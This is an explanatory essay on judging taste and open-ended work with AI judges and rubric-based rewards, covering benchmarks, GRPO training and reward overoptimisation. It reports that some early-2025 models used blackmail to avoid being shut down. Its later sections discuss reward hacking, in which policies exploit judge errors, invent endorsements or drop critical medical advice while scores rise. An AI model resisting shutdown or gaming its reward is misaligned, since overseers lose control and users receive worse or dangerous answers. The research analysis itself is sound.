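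According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Judgment*, Immanuel Kant set two basic conditions for a judgement of taste, subjectivity and universality. People who call something beautiful are judging from their own response, but in Kant's view they are also demanding that everyone else agree, rather than predicting that everyone will. If I call a poem beautiful and a survey finds that most people dislike it, that doesn't show I'm wrong, though I may want to read the poem again.

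A predictor of taste only forecasts how people will respond to a work. Whether that is enough depends on the goal. A charity that wants its appeal to move donors needs a forecast of their response, but a forecast of how the public would vote is irrelevant to a poetry prize.

The choice of human raters can change the result a great deal. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compared ratings of summaries by experts, paid online workers and two model judges. On coherence, consistency and relevance, both models agreed with the experts more than the workers did, by 0.41 to 0.99 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The workers' most common score was 4 on every criterion, which suggests that they weren't distinguishing much between the criteria. An evaluator who checked the models against the workers' ratings would have learned little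 about what experts think.

Another problem with votes is that voters influence one another. Earlier experiments on cultural markets found that people judge the same works differently depending on what they know about other people's choices. A model trained on votes therefore learns partly about how works become popular.

### Experiments on creative writing

In 2024 Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues turned a standard psychological test of creativity into 14 yes-or-no tests for short stories. Ten experts in creative writing applied them to 48 stories, some by professional authors and some by AI models of the time. The models' stories passed between a tenth and a third as many tests as the professionals' did. The tests were clear enough for experts to use, but when the researchers had models of that period apply them, no model's verdicts correlated positively with the experts'.

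Later benchmarks test only whether a judge can pick which of two texts people prefer. *LitBench* (2025) takes its 2,480 test pairs from stories that Reddit users had voted on. The best model judge without special training agreed with the voters 73% of the time, and models trained on similar pairs reached 78%. *EnGRICH* (2026) reused the benchmark and showed judges every pair in both orders to cancel out position bias.

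In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2025) object that Reddit votes also reflect popularity and timing. To isolate taste as far as possible, they built WritingPreferenceBench, with 1,200 pairs of texts in English and 600 in Chinese. Twenty AI models wrote the texts, which included poems, stories, speeches and adverts. An automatic filter removed those with serious errors. Eleven annotators, each with eight hours of training, scored the rest from 0 to 3, where 3 meant creative enough to publish and 2 meant competent but predictable. The researchers kept a pair only if the texts did not differ too much in length and at least two of three annotators preferred the same one, by at least one point.

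On these pairs, 14 model judges agreed with the annotators 53.9% of the time on average, when guessing would give 50%. Four standard reward models, which read a text and output a score, averaged 52.7%. The 81.8% that the abstract reports for reward models that write out their reasoning before deciding is one model's English score. The three models of this type averaged about 65% across both languages, and one of them scored 50.3% on the Chinese pairs. Reasoning didn't reliably help the general-purpose judges either. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, scored 48.1% in English.

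Ying and colleagues also stress that results vary widely by genre. One reward model got only 18.2% of Chinese poetry pairs right. But nearly all the Chinese poetry scores are multiples of one eleventh, so there were probably just 11 pairs, and 18.2% would be two correct answers. Two of the reward models also have almost identical scores in all eight English genres, which looks like a copying mistake. The overall averages are more trustworthy because they rest on many more pairs. They show that judges from 2025 had great difficulty once the obvious errors were gone, but they don't show how models from late 2026 would do.

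The contrast with LitBench may arise because the texts in its Reddit pairs differ in basic competence, which a judge can spot without much taste. It may also be that Reddit voters' tastes are easier to predict than those of 11 trained annotators. We can't tell from either benchmark which explanation is right.

### How much of taste people can put into words

The largest study so far compares written criteria directly with learned prediction. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, collected 2.8 million texts and 317 million real verdicts on them, from joke votes to book deals and conference acceptances. For each of 42 prediction tasks they built three predictors:

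- one that uses only programs, which might count words or check whether code runs
- one that adds written criteria, such as "no stumbles read aloud", which a language model scores
- one that trains a language model on the texts and verdicts themselves, along with the criteria scores

Algorithms searched for the best programs and criteria, so the comparison doesn't depend on one person's rubric. It measures how likely a predictor is to score a randomly chosen successful text above a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. Random guessing gives 0.5.

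In predicting votes on stories in a Reddit writing forum, 8 criteria scored 0.607 and 144 criteria scored 0.665, where guessing scores 0.5. The researchers estimated that searching for more criteria indefinitely would raise the score only to about 0.668, and better prompts and stronger judges added little. A trained model reached 0.79, so the 144 criteria captured 57% of its gain over guessing. Some of the model's lead came from clues unrelated to quality, and its score fell towards 0.73 as the researchers controlled for more of them. Measured against 0.73, the criteria captured up to 72% of the gain, which still leaves a substantial gap.

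One example shows what the criteria miss. Two predictors ranked the same 22 candidates for a story about a necromancer. The one with written criteria picked a scene between a master and an apprentice, half of it dialogue, with top marks for rising tension and payoff but none for voice. The trained model picked a first-person account with no dialogue and the opposite marks. Each ranked the other's pick about tenth. Nobody asked people which of the two they preferred. On real stories with known votes, when the predictors disagreed, the trained model's pick won 1.5 times as often as the other's.

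Written criteria captured about 85% of what the trained model could predict about votes on jokes, even though Spangher and colleagues had expected humour to be one of the hardest fields to put into words. Programs did badly on humour, so jokes are hard to check by rule but fairly easy to judge against written criteria, at least for a language model that has learned what people find funny. Creative writing and the peer review of research papers had the largest gaps.

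The results also depended on who judged the stories. The written criteria predicted experts' lists of the best stories as well as the trained model did, but for crowd votes they captured only 57%. Experts may apply standards that they have learned to state. But expert selections were also often the hardest to predict, so the criteria and the model may have performed equally well because both predicted poorly.

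Spangher and colleagues ruled out several explanations for the gaps, such as too few criteria or a weak judge, but they didn't show what the trained model had learned. They don't claim that the gaps consist of tacit knowledge, meaning things people know but can't say. The safer conclusion for evaluators is that a good rubric for stories can perform well above chance and still miss something that examples contain.

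Results are similar for experts judging visual design. *The Human Creativity Benchmark* (2026) predicted that they would agree on standards such as readability and differ on style. They tended to, but the division wasn't clean. One brand designer thought four images were all good enough to use, and chose between them by "the sense of life" in some of them. A rubric could include that phrase, but different designers might well see life in different images.

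### When a good idea becomes a formula

Sibley's examples concern features within one work. A work's quality also depends partly on what other works exist. The first poem to compare time to a river may have been striking, but the ten-thousandth is not, even if the words are just as good. A judge who knows no other poems can't tell the difference.

Spangher and colleagues found signs of this when two people looked for common features in texts that the written criteria undervalued. In 22% of these texts, they noticed something that only shows up in comparison with other texts, usually a new concept, approach or style. They often found overused idioms, such as obvious puns and clichéd titles, in the texts used for contrast. People could spot these things but had trouble describing them further.

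A program can measure how similar a poem is to a collection of earlier ones and reject close copies. This is another of the negative checks that Sibley's concession allows. But the check can't show that a poem is original in the sense critics care about, because a string of random words is also unlike every earlier poem.

The problem grows when one agent produces many works, because an evaluator who wants variety has to judge the whole set as well as each work. Suppose a charity asks for 500 appeals and every one opens with a child looking out of a rainy window. A judge who grades the appeals separately may give each opening full marks, but a donor who receives three of them will be tired of the image. *Artificial Hivemind* reported that different models also give strikingly similar answers to creative requests, though other researchers dispute this, as the previous section noted.

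Successful features also lose their effect over time. If readers like surprise endings, writers will supply more of them, and readers will start to expect them. A predictor trained on last year's favourites may then give high scores to what now bores readers. The sociologist Harry Collins and the philosopher Martin Kusch, whom Spangher and colleagues cite, argue that some activities can't have a fixed rule because the people involved keep changing what counts as doing them. Their example is a love letter, which isn't genuine if the writer copies it from a template.

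### Tact and research taste

Some qualities that need judgement are not aesthetic. A kitchen's cleanliness isn't a matter of taste in Sibley's sense, but food-safety inspectors who applied the same written code to identical conditions disagreed 60% of the time, according to research that Spangher and colleagues cite. Reviewing each other's work helped the inspectors more than extra rules did. Each part of the argument about beauty has to be tested again before it is applied to other qualities.

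Sibley lists "discourteous" with "intelligent" among the ordinary words that apply once enough of the relevant features are present. If an agent insults a customer, ignores an apology and ends the conversation, anyone can call it discourteous without exercising taste. So the claim that no checklist can settle an aesthetic judgment doesn't extend to rudeness. It may hold for subtler kinds of tact, since the same joke can comfort one grieving person and hurt another. It is easier to decide whose response counts for a tactful message than for a poem, because the message is meant for a particular person, who can often say how it felt.

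Research taste, the ability to tell which ideas are worth pursuing, also differs from beauty because it is largely a forecast that later results can show to be wrong. Unlike a reader who dislikes a popular poem, a reviewer who dismisses an idea that goes on to transform the field has made a mistake. But results arrive late, and until they do, evaluators depend on experts who disagree. Novelty and the choice of judges matter here as much as in fiction. In the study by Spangher and colleagues, the criteria that predicted a paper's citations only partly matched those that predicted prizes.

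AI judges can match expert opinion on research surprisingly well. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), five experts compared ten pairs of reports on research that AI systems had carried out. A model judge agreed with the individual experts 68% of the time, while two experts who saw the same pair agreed 58% of the time.

If five experts split four to one, a judge that sides with the majority agrees with 80% of them, but only 6 of the 10 possible pairs of experts agree with each other. Anything that predicts the majority will look better than the average expert on this measure, so the higher agreement doesn't show that the judge has better taste. With ten pairs of reports, the 68% figure is also uncertain by about 13 points in either direction.

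Agreement among several model judges is even weaker evidence. *LitReview Arena* (2026) compared experts and models as judges of AI-written literature reviews. The experts agreed with one another on overall usefulness 86% of the time, so the quality of a review was not just a matter of opinion. Two models from different companies agreed with each other more than 70% of the time on every criterion, including those on which they matched the experts poorly. This is probably because both favoured fluent, well-formatted text and gave too little weight to whether the cited papers supported the claims. Judges of literature reviews can partly correct for this by opening the cited papers, but judges of poems have no equivalent check.

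## Training on rubric scores

To make an agent better at writing fundraising appeals, developers have to use its scores to adjust the model so that appeals like the high-scoring ones become more likely. This takes thousands of scores, which model judges make affordable. In a small training run that *Autorubric* (2026) describes, a judge scored about 12,800 answers for roughly $12, or a tenth of a cent each.

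### How scores change a model

A common training method is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Rubric System*, give its formula, which amounts to five steps:

1. The policy writes a group of answers to the same request, often 8 or 16.
2. A program or a model judge gives each answer a reward.
3. A program subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are. This gives the answer's advantage.
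4. Training makes every token of an answer with a positive advantage slightly more likely, and every token of an answer with a negative advantage slightly less likely. A cap limits how much one update can change, and a penalty can keep the policy close to its starting point.
5. The updated policy writes new answers, and the cycle starts again.

Suppose four appeals earn rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6. The average is 0.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.14, so the advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. Training makes the last appeal more likely and the first less likely, and the two average ones have no effect.

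Only differences in reward within the group matter. If a judge scores all four appeals too high by the same amount, the advantages stay the same. If all four get the same reward, the policy learns nothing from them.

Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies small differences in reward. Rewards of 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51 produce the same advantages as rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 1, so a judge's arbitrary preference among equally good answers can affect the policy as much as the difference between success and failure. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan et al., 2026) uses a variant that leaves out the division.

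GRPO also doesn't identify which part of an answer earned the reward. If a moving appeal contains a false donation total and still scores above the group's average, training makes the false total more likely along with the rest of the appeal.

### A rubric as the reward

Verifiable rewards had worked well for mathematics and code, and Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, extended the approach to questions without a single right answer. Each question has its own rubric of k criteria. If criterion j has weight wⱼ, and cⱼ is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 when it doesn't, the reward is

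r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives a weighted sum as the general form of a rubric reward. PaperBench grades with a weighted average, which is one such sum.

A verifiable reward is the special case of this formula where k is 1, the weight is 1, and the only criterion is one a program can check, such as "matches the answer key" or "passes the tests". The reward is then 1 or 0. A longer rubric adds partial credit, which helps GRPO on hard questions. If all 16 answers are wrong, scoring against an answer key gives them all zero and the policy learns nothing, but a rubric can still reward the answers that got further. However, most of the rubric's criteria need a fallible judge instead of a program.

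Gunjal and colleagues didn't tune a weight for every criterion. They sorted the criteria into four categories with fixed weights:

| Category | Weight | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Essential | 1.0 | A critical fact or safety check |
| Important | 0.7 | Key reasoning or completeness |
| Optional | 0.3 | Helpful style or extra detail |
| Pitfall | 0.9 | A common mistake, worded so that avoiding it earns credit |

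One of the medical questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate a man with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer is to start with about 150, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. The rubric has two essential criteria, three important, one optional and one pitfall, so the weights add up to 5.3.

An answer could calculate 780 correctly but recommend giving all of it. It would miss the criteria for the safe dose (1.0), the reason for a partial correction (0.7) and the warning about correcting too fast (0.9). If it met every other criterion, its reward would be 2.7/5.3, or 0.51. If the other answers in its group scored lower, training would make this dangerous advice more likely.

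Gunjal and colleagues also tried scoring without a formula. The judge reads the whole rubric, including the category labels, and gives the answer one holistic score from 1 to 10, which a program rescales to between 0 and 1.

### What the rubrics added

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on about 20,000 medical questions and, separately, on about 20,000 science questions. OpenAI models wrote the rubrics from reference answers, and each rubric had 7.5 criteria on average. Qwen2.5-7B wrote 16 answers to each question, and GPT-4o-mini judged them. Training lasted 300 updates.

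In another experiment, the researchers trained models on 3,500 conversations from HealthBench, the health-advice test with rubrics written by physicians, and tested them on 1,000 others. Every rubric method in this comparison used the single 1-to-10 score.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers, with no reward | 20.4% |
| Judge's score from 1 to 10, with no rubric | 23.9% |
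| Judge's score after comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric that an AI wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubric that an AI wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

The best rubric method beat the plain score by 12 points, but showing the judge a reference answer, with no rubric, added 7.8 points. A rubric written without a reference added 8.1. Gunjal and colleagues say that even their weakest rubric method significantly surpassed the reference-answer method, but the difference in the table is 0.3 points.

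The AI-written rubrics' lead over the physicians' is also probably too small to matter. Another of the study's tables lists a score of 37.2% for what appears to be the same AI-rubric method, so a one-point difference could easily be chance. If so, developers with good reference answers may not need experts to write every rubric.

GPT-4o-mini graded responses in both training and the main tests, so some of the improvement may reflect that judge's preferences. The science results are more reassuring because GPQA-Diamond is a multiple-choice test with an answer key. On that test, the policy trained with rubrics scored up to 7% higher, in relative terms, than one trained on plain 1-to-10 scores.

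### Why one score beat the weighted sum

In the main medicine and science experiments, the single score did better overall than the weighted sum. Gunjal and colleagues suggest this is because fixed weights are brittle and hard to tune, although they didn't test this explanation directly. In the bicarbonate example, a judge who sees the whole rubric can give the dangerous answer 2 out of 10, while the weighted sum has to give it half marks.

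The category labels in the rubrics seem to have added little. The HealthBench score was 38.8% without them and 37.2% with them. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%, so the less important criteria seem to have helped, even though labeling their importance didn't.

The weighted sum is easier to inspect because, if the policy starts leaving out warnings, a developer can see which criterion failed to penalise the omission.

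Gunjal and colleagues also tried one generic rubric for every question, with four criteria that the answer be correct, complete, concise and useful. It did worse than rubrics for individual questions because, they argue, it left out each question's requirements and common mistakes. For example, a judge applying "correct" to the bicarbonate question has to know the safe dose, which the specific rubric includes. Generic criteria may also fail to separate the answers in a group, since all 16 could be equally concise.

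A fixed rubric can still work well. Motwani and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B on health questions using the same 13 general criteria for every question. Its HealthBench score improved by 14.6%, compared with 13.5% when training used a separate rubric for each conversation. They introduced the criteria one at a time, with the newest receiving half of the total weight. They took the criteria from HealthBench's own rubrics, so these match the test more closely than criteria such as "correct" and "concise" do.

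### Comparing answers in pairs

Jia and colleagues, at Alibaba, combine rubrics with pairwise comparison in their Open Rubric System, released in February 2026.

The judge lists the main differences between the two answers. It then writes criteria that fit those differences, following a general guide on what to prioritise and which failures are unacceptable. It scores the first answer on each criterion from −2 (much worse than the second) to +2 (much better). A program takes the weighted average of the scores.

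Suppose two charity appeals both give the correct donation total, but one opens with a story and the other with statistics. A fixed rubric would give both the same points for the total, while the pairwise rubric can focus on the openings.

Comparing every pair in a group of 16 answers would take 120 comparisons, so the system picks one answer at random and compares the other 15 with it. Programs check requirements such as word limits. An answer gains a fixed amount of reward for each requirement it meets and loses the same amount for each one it fails.

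Jia and colleagues trained the same in-house model with three different rewards and compared the results on five benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Reward model | Rubric, one answer at a time | Rubric, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 82.3 | 82.7 | 83.0 |
| IFScale (following many instructions) | 54.8 | 56.2 | 59.0 |
| EQ-Bench (emotional understanding) | 82.2 | 81.6 | 81.2 |
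| JudgeMark-v2 (judging writing) | 43.8 | 49.4 | 54.4 |
| Chinese SimpleQA (facts) | 78.9 | 77.2 | 79.1 |
| Average | 68.4 | 69.4 | 71.3 |

Pairwise rubrics did best on average, but JudgeMark-v2 accounts for almost three-quarters of their lead over the reward model. On EQ-Bench they did slightly worse. The results therefore support pairwise rubrics for some skills more than for open-ended work in general.

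Comparing pairs seems to help most where absolute scoring is hardest. Motwani and colleagues also used pairwise rewards, and tested training without them. In creative writing, the trained model's win rate against the untrained one fell from 73.9% to 55.7%. On health questions, the improvement fell only from 14.6% to 13.4%. They point out that a judge can score a criterion like "lists all side effects" fairly consistently without a comparison, but that this is harder for "has a clear plot structure".

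Their judge was a frozen copy of the model from before this training, so no stronger model or human supplied the verdicts. This can work if recognising the better of two stories is easier than writing it. To test that, the researchers had the model write several stories and choose the best by comparing them all. GPT-5.2 preferred the chosen stories to single attempts, and its preference grew with the number of candidates.

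Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories and also preferred the trained model's, choosing them 70.5% of the time. Model judges' scores may have been useful for training here because stories by a very small model probably still have faults that even a weak judge can recognise. Model judges did barely better than chance on WritingPreferenceBench, but that benchmark had removed texts with serious errors.

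### A program or a judge for each criterion

EverydayBench used programs to grade some criteria and model judges to grade others. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) applied the same division to training. Its method, RLR³, trains models to answer questions about images, for example by reading a chart or counting objects.

If a criterion requires a particular value, a language model extracts the policy's value from its answer and a program compares it with the correct one. The extractor doesn't have the correct value, so it can't copy it by mistake. Other criteria go to a judge, which gives no credit, half credit or full credit. Neither the extractor nor the judge gets the image, because either might use it to work out the answer and then credit the policy with that answer.

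The reward is a weighted sum of these scores, unless the answer fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. In that case the reward is zero, as it would be for the dangerous bicarbonate answer.

Yu and colleagues, at Huawei, compared RLR³ with ordinary verifiable rewards on three sets of training questions. The figures are averages over 15 benchmarks, on which the untrained model scored 73.5:

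| Training questions | Verifiable reward | RLR³ |
|---|---|---|
| ViRL | 76.4 | 77.7 |
| OpenMMR | 76.4 | 78.1 |
| DeepVision | 77.4 | 78.2 |

The gains over verifiable rewards are small but consistent. For both methods, the researchers reported the saved version of the model that did best on these same benchmarks, so all the trained scores are probably a little high. The benchmarks also mostly have definite answers, so the results show that extra criteria can help with partly checkable work but provide little evidence about open-ended tasks such as writing a poem or planning a party.

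The researchers also built 1,000 bad answers to measure how often the scoring system gave undeserved credit. When an answer discussed the problem but never gave a final answer, the system wrongly credited 11.5% of the criteria. Showing the extractor the correct values raised this to 15.7%, but accuracy on ordinary answers hardly changed, at 95.0% and 94.6%. A developer who tested only ordinary answers would have missed the increase in undeserved credit, which a policy could learn to exploit during training.

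### What AI companies use

According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), AI feedback began to play a larger role in training in late 2024 and 2025, when researchers wanted to extend the use of verifiable rewards. The book says developers often start with a general rubric for a subject, and a supervising model then scores more specific criteria for each request.

Companies also use reward models trained on human preferences. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), Yin, Fu and colleagues note that released models are often trained with both these and verifiable rewards, citing DeepSeek-R1 (2025) and Qwen3 (2025).

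Anthropic has used learned rewards to change behaviour as well as to improve answers. Some early-2025 models would resort to blackmail to avoid being shut down. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike reports that Anthropic addressed this kind of behaviour with example responses, practice scenarios and AI-generated data for reward modelling. The behaviour fell to almost zero in the company's tests from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onward. Anthropic used all three together, so it isn't clear how much the reward data contributed.

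Leike also proposes rubrics for parts of alignment research that nobody can yet measure. Researchers would write a rubric, train against it and revise it until a policy could no longer exploit it easily. This is a plan for automated researchers and doesn't describe how Claude was trained. Alibaba's experiment with its in-house model is more direct evidence that a large developer has trained on rubric scores, but it doesn't establish how much those scores contribute to any released model.

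### Whether skill carries over from checkable tasks

Developers would have less need for rubric rewards if training on mathematics also made models better at open-ended work. Yin and colleagues tested this by training copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 requests each. They used the same training method for every copy but varied the requests and the source of the reward. They tested open-ended conversation with AlpacaEval 2, in which a model judge compares the trained model's answers with another model's.

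| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Code (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics with an answer key | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Mathematics with a reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 |
| Conversation with a reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

Training on mathematics clearly improved conversation scores, but only about half as much as training on conversation did. Another model, General-Reasoner-4B, was trained on 46 times as many checkable questions, drawn from many subjects, but its conversation score of 30.3 didn't close the gap. When Yin and colleagues repeated the grading with Gemini 3.8 Flash, all the scores were lower but their order stayed the same.

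Skill carried over more fully from conversation to mathematics than the reverse. Training on conversation, without any answer key, improved performance in mathematics and code almost as much as training on mathematics did. Training with an answer key was still slightly better on the hardest competition problems.

Some of this transfer may come from the model learning to respond to requests properly rather than gaining new skill. Qwen3-4B-Base is a raw text predictor, and its score of 4.3 on conversation suggests that it often failed to do this. Almost any training that rewards good answers might fix that. This would also explain why just 1,000 conversation requests were enough for most of the improvement in mathematics and code. The experiment also covered only single replies, so we can't infer from it how well skill would carry over to an agent's week-long project.

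Other studies find transfer between checkable tasks, with limits. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) cites evidence that models learn general strategies, such as splitting a problem into cases, and apply them in new fields. It also examines training in which a model reasons validly and reaches high accuracy but doesn't improve on unfamiliar problems. Changing which strategies the training encouraged improved the results. *Rethinking “RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes”* (2026) cites a study in which trained models could recombine learned skills but remained weak on "transformative" tasks.

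Motwani and colleagues cite research showing that models' performance on open-ended tasks has fallen further behind their performance on checkable ones as training with verifiable rewards has grown. Training on checkable tasks may still help somewhat with open-ended ones, since both can improve while one improves faster.

In January 2026, Leike reported limited progress on hard fuzzy tasks. Anthropic's best guess at the reason is that the fuzzy tasks for which it has labels don't benefit from reasoning. If so, a model that has learned from mathematics to reason better would gain little on them. Reasoning didn't reliably help general-purpose judges on WritingPreferenceBench either.

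This guess applies only to tasks with labels. Careful reasoning may well help a model choose a research direction, but without trustworthy labels for good choices, researchers can't measure whether a model trained on mathematics has become better at choosing.

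## How training raises the score without improving the work

Rubric scores, model judges' verdicts and users' thumbs-up ratings are all proxies for the quality of the work. They tend to be more favorable when the work is better, so developers can use them as rewards. But training can also raise a score without improving the work, and the score then stops tracking quality.

The British economist Charles Goodhart made the general point in a 1975 article on monetary policy, writing that an observed statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Goodhart's law is now better known in the shorter form "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

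The short form is too strong if taken literally, because some errors in a measure only waste part of the effort to raise it, and others let the score rise while quality falls.

### Noise in the score

Suppose an agent writes 100 appeals for a charity, which wants to send the best one. The quality of the appeals follows a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A judge gives each appeal a score equal to its quality plus a random error. The errors follow the same distribution and are independent of quality.

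The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning appeal scores about 3.5. Part of that is luck. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the part that is real. When both averages are zero, it reduces to

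expected quality = score × V / (V + N)

where V is the variance of quality and N is the variance of the error. Here the two are equal, so half the score is real and the winning appeal has a true quality of about 1.8. That is less than the score suggests, and less than the 2.5 that a perfect judge would find, but it is far better than the average appeal. With 10,000 appeals to choose from, the winner would score about 5.4 and have a quality of about 2.7. The score exaggerates more and more, yet choosing from more appeals still helps.

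This holds if the judge's errors are unrelated to quality and are either normally distributed or very small. A judge that occasionally makes enormous errors is more dangerous, because the highest scores may come mostly from those errors.

### Errors that a policy can produce

Now suppose that the agent invents an endorsement by a famous actor in one of every 1,000 appeals. The judge can't check the endorsement, which raises the appeal's score by 6 but lowers its true quality by 2.

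If the charity only picks the best of 100 appeals, this does limited damage. An appeal with an invented endorsement turns up in about 10% of batches and usually wins when it does, but the winners' average quality is still about 1.4.

Training is different because it changes what the policy writes. At first, an invented endorsement turns up less than 2% of the time in groups of 16 appeals. When it does, it almost always earns the highest advantage in its group, so GRPO makes it more likely. Eventually every appeal may contain one. The average appeal would then score 6 but have a quality of −2, lower than before training.

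For training, the judge's error rate on current work matters less than whether the policy can find a mistake the judge makes and trigger it repeatedly.

### Rising scores and falling quality

Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, measured how far a policy can be optimised against a proxy before quality falls. They needed far more human verdicts than they could afford, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges and treated its scores as true quality. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its verdicts, then optimised GPT-3 models against those proxies.

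They measured how far each policy had moved from its starting point by its KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same answers. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score for picking the best of n answers followed

gold score = d(α − βd)

where α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. The score rises at first, peaks at d = α/2β, and is back where it started at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, with β log d in place of βd. Because ordinary noise can't make quality fall, the decline must have had another cause, such as rare large errors or flaws that the policy could exploit.

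Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores. Penalizing the policy for moving away from the original model only made it stop earlier. At any given distance, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that train a policy directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. Nearly the same formula fitted the results. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline and may have made it worse.

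Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a policy can safely move given the amount of preference data behind its proxy. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√(the smaller of log M and K)

So a policy can usefully move until K is about log M, after which the data can't support further improvement. The gain grows slowly with more data. If the formula held that far, doubling the gain from 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion comparisons. The formula closely fitted experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model. Aouad and colleagues compare the process to using noisy comparisons to pick the best of many normal draws, much like the charity choosing among its appeals.

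### Judges that give undeserved credit

A rubric reward can fail in two ways. The judge may wrongly decide that an answer meets a criterion, or the rubric may leave out something important even though the judge is right about every criterion. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between these failures.

In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B) grading its answers against rubrics. A panel of three leading models that took no part in the training (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then graded the same answers against the same rubrics. On the untrained model's medical answers, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of criteria and the stronger judge on 92%.

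Every 25 updates, the researchers checked the criteria that the training judge had just started to credit. They counted a credit as wrong only if all three panel members rejected it, so they probably missed some wrong credits. With the weak judge, the share of wrong credits rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Even the starting figures are high, perhaps because many verdicts that have just changed are borderline. With the stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not trend upward.

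The wrong credits were of three types, which the question about sodium bicarbonate from *Rubrics as Rewards* can illustrate:

- **Partly met (36%).** The criterion asks for a safe dose and the reason for it. The answer gives only the dose, and the judge gives credit.
- **Never stated (35%).** The criterion asks for a warning about correcting the acidity too fast. The judge infers from the low dose that the answer takes this risk into account.
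- **Loosely related (29%).** The criterion asks for repeated checks of one particular blood value. The answer recommends "monitoring the patient", and the judge accepts it.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the stronger one, but the mix of types was nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. A better judge seems to make fewer mistakes of the same kinds. This suggests that splitting any criterion that contains an "and" could fix the first type.

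On HealthBench, the policy trained with the weak judge did best after 200 updates and had lost a quarter of its gain by update 450. The policy trained with the stronger judge was still improving when training ended.

### A good judge with an incomplete rubric

The stronger judge did not solve the second problem. When the panel of three models compared medical answers from before and after training, it preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of the questions if it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% if it did not.

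The panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on several qualities. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics mostly reward answers for including specific content. Criteria that did this, such as mentioning a symptom or including a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight. Only 8.6% went to criteria that required the judge to check a fact or the answer to leave something out. During training, the share of the first kind that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the second kind that they met fell slightly. It is much easier for a rubric writer to list what a good answer should mention than to list all the ways an answer could ramble or mislead.

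This evidence is correlational, as Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge. They didn't retrain the model with a different balance of criteria to see whether the problem went away.

### Why a sum rewards cheap criteria

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes the problem to the aggregation rule. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions with an ordinary weighted sum as that rule, then measured coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on each conversation's detailed rubric, the kind of score that training raises. Appropriateness is the score on HealthBench's standard physician criteria, which were not used in training and include, for example, whether an answer states clearly that someone needs emergency care.

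Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters in response to a prompt that said only "My baby has a fever", and it failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

In a weighted sum, a criterion is worth the same however hard it is to meet. A correct decision about whether someone needs a hospital may earn no more than a reminder to drink water, and a small model can learn the reminder much faster. The same weakness let the answer without an ambulance beat the one with it by 10/15 to 9/15, but here training also reinforces such answers.

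The researchers showed this by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, and adding a needless, risky test did not lower it at all. An answer could therefore score higher after losing its main advice and gaining one medical term.

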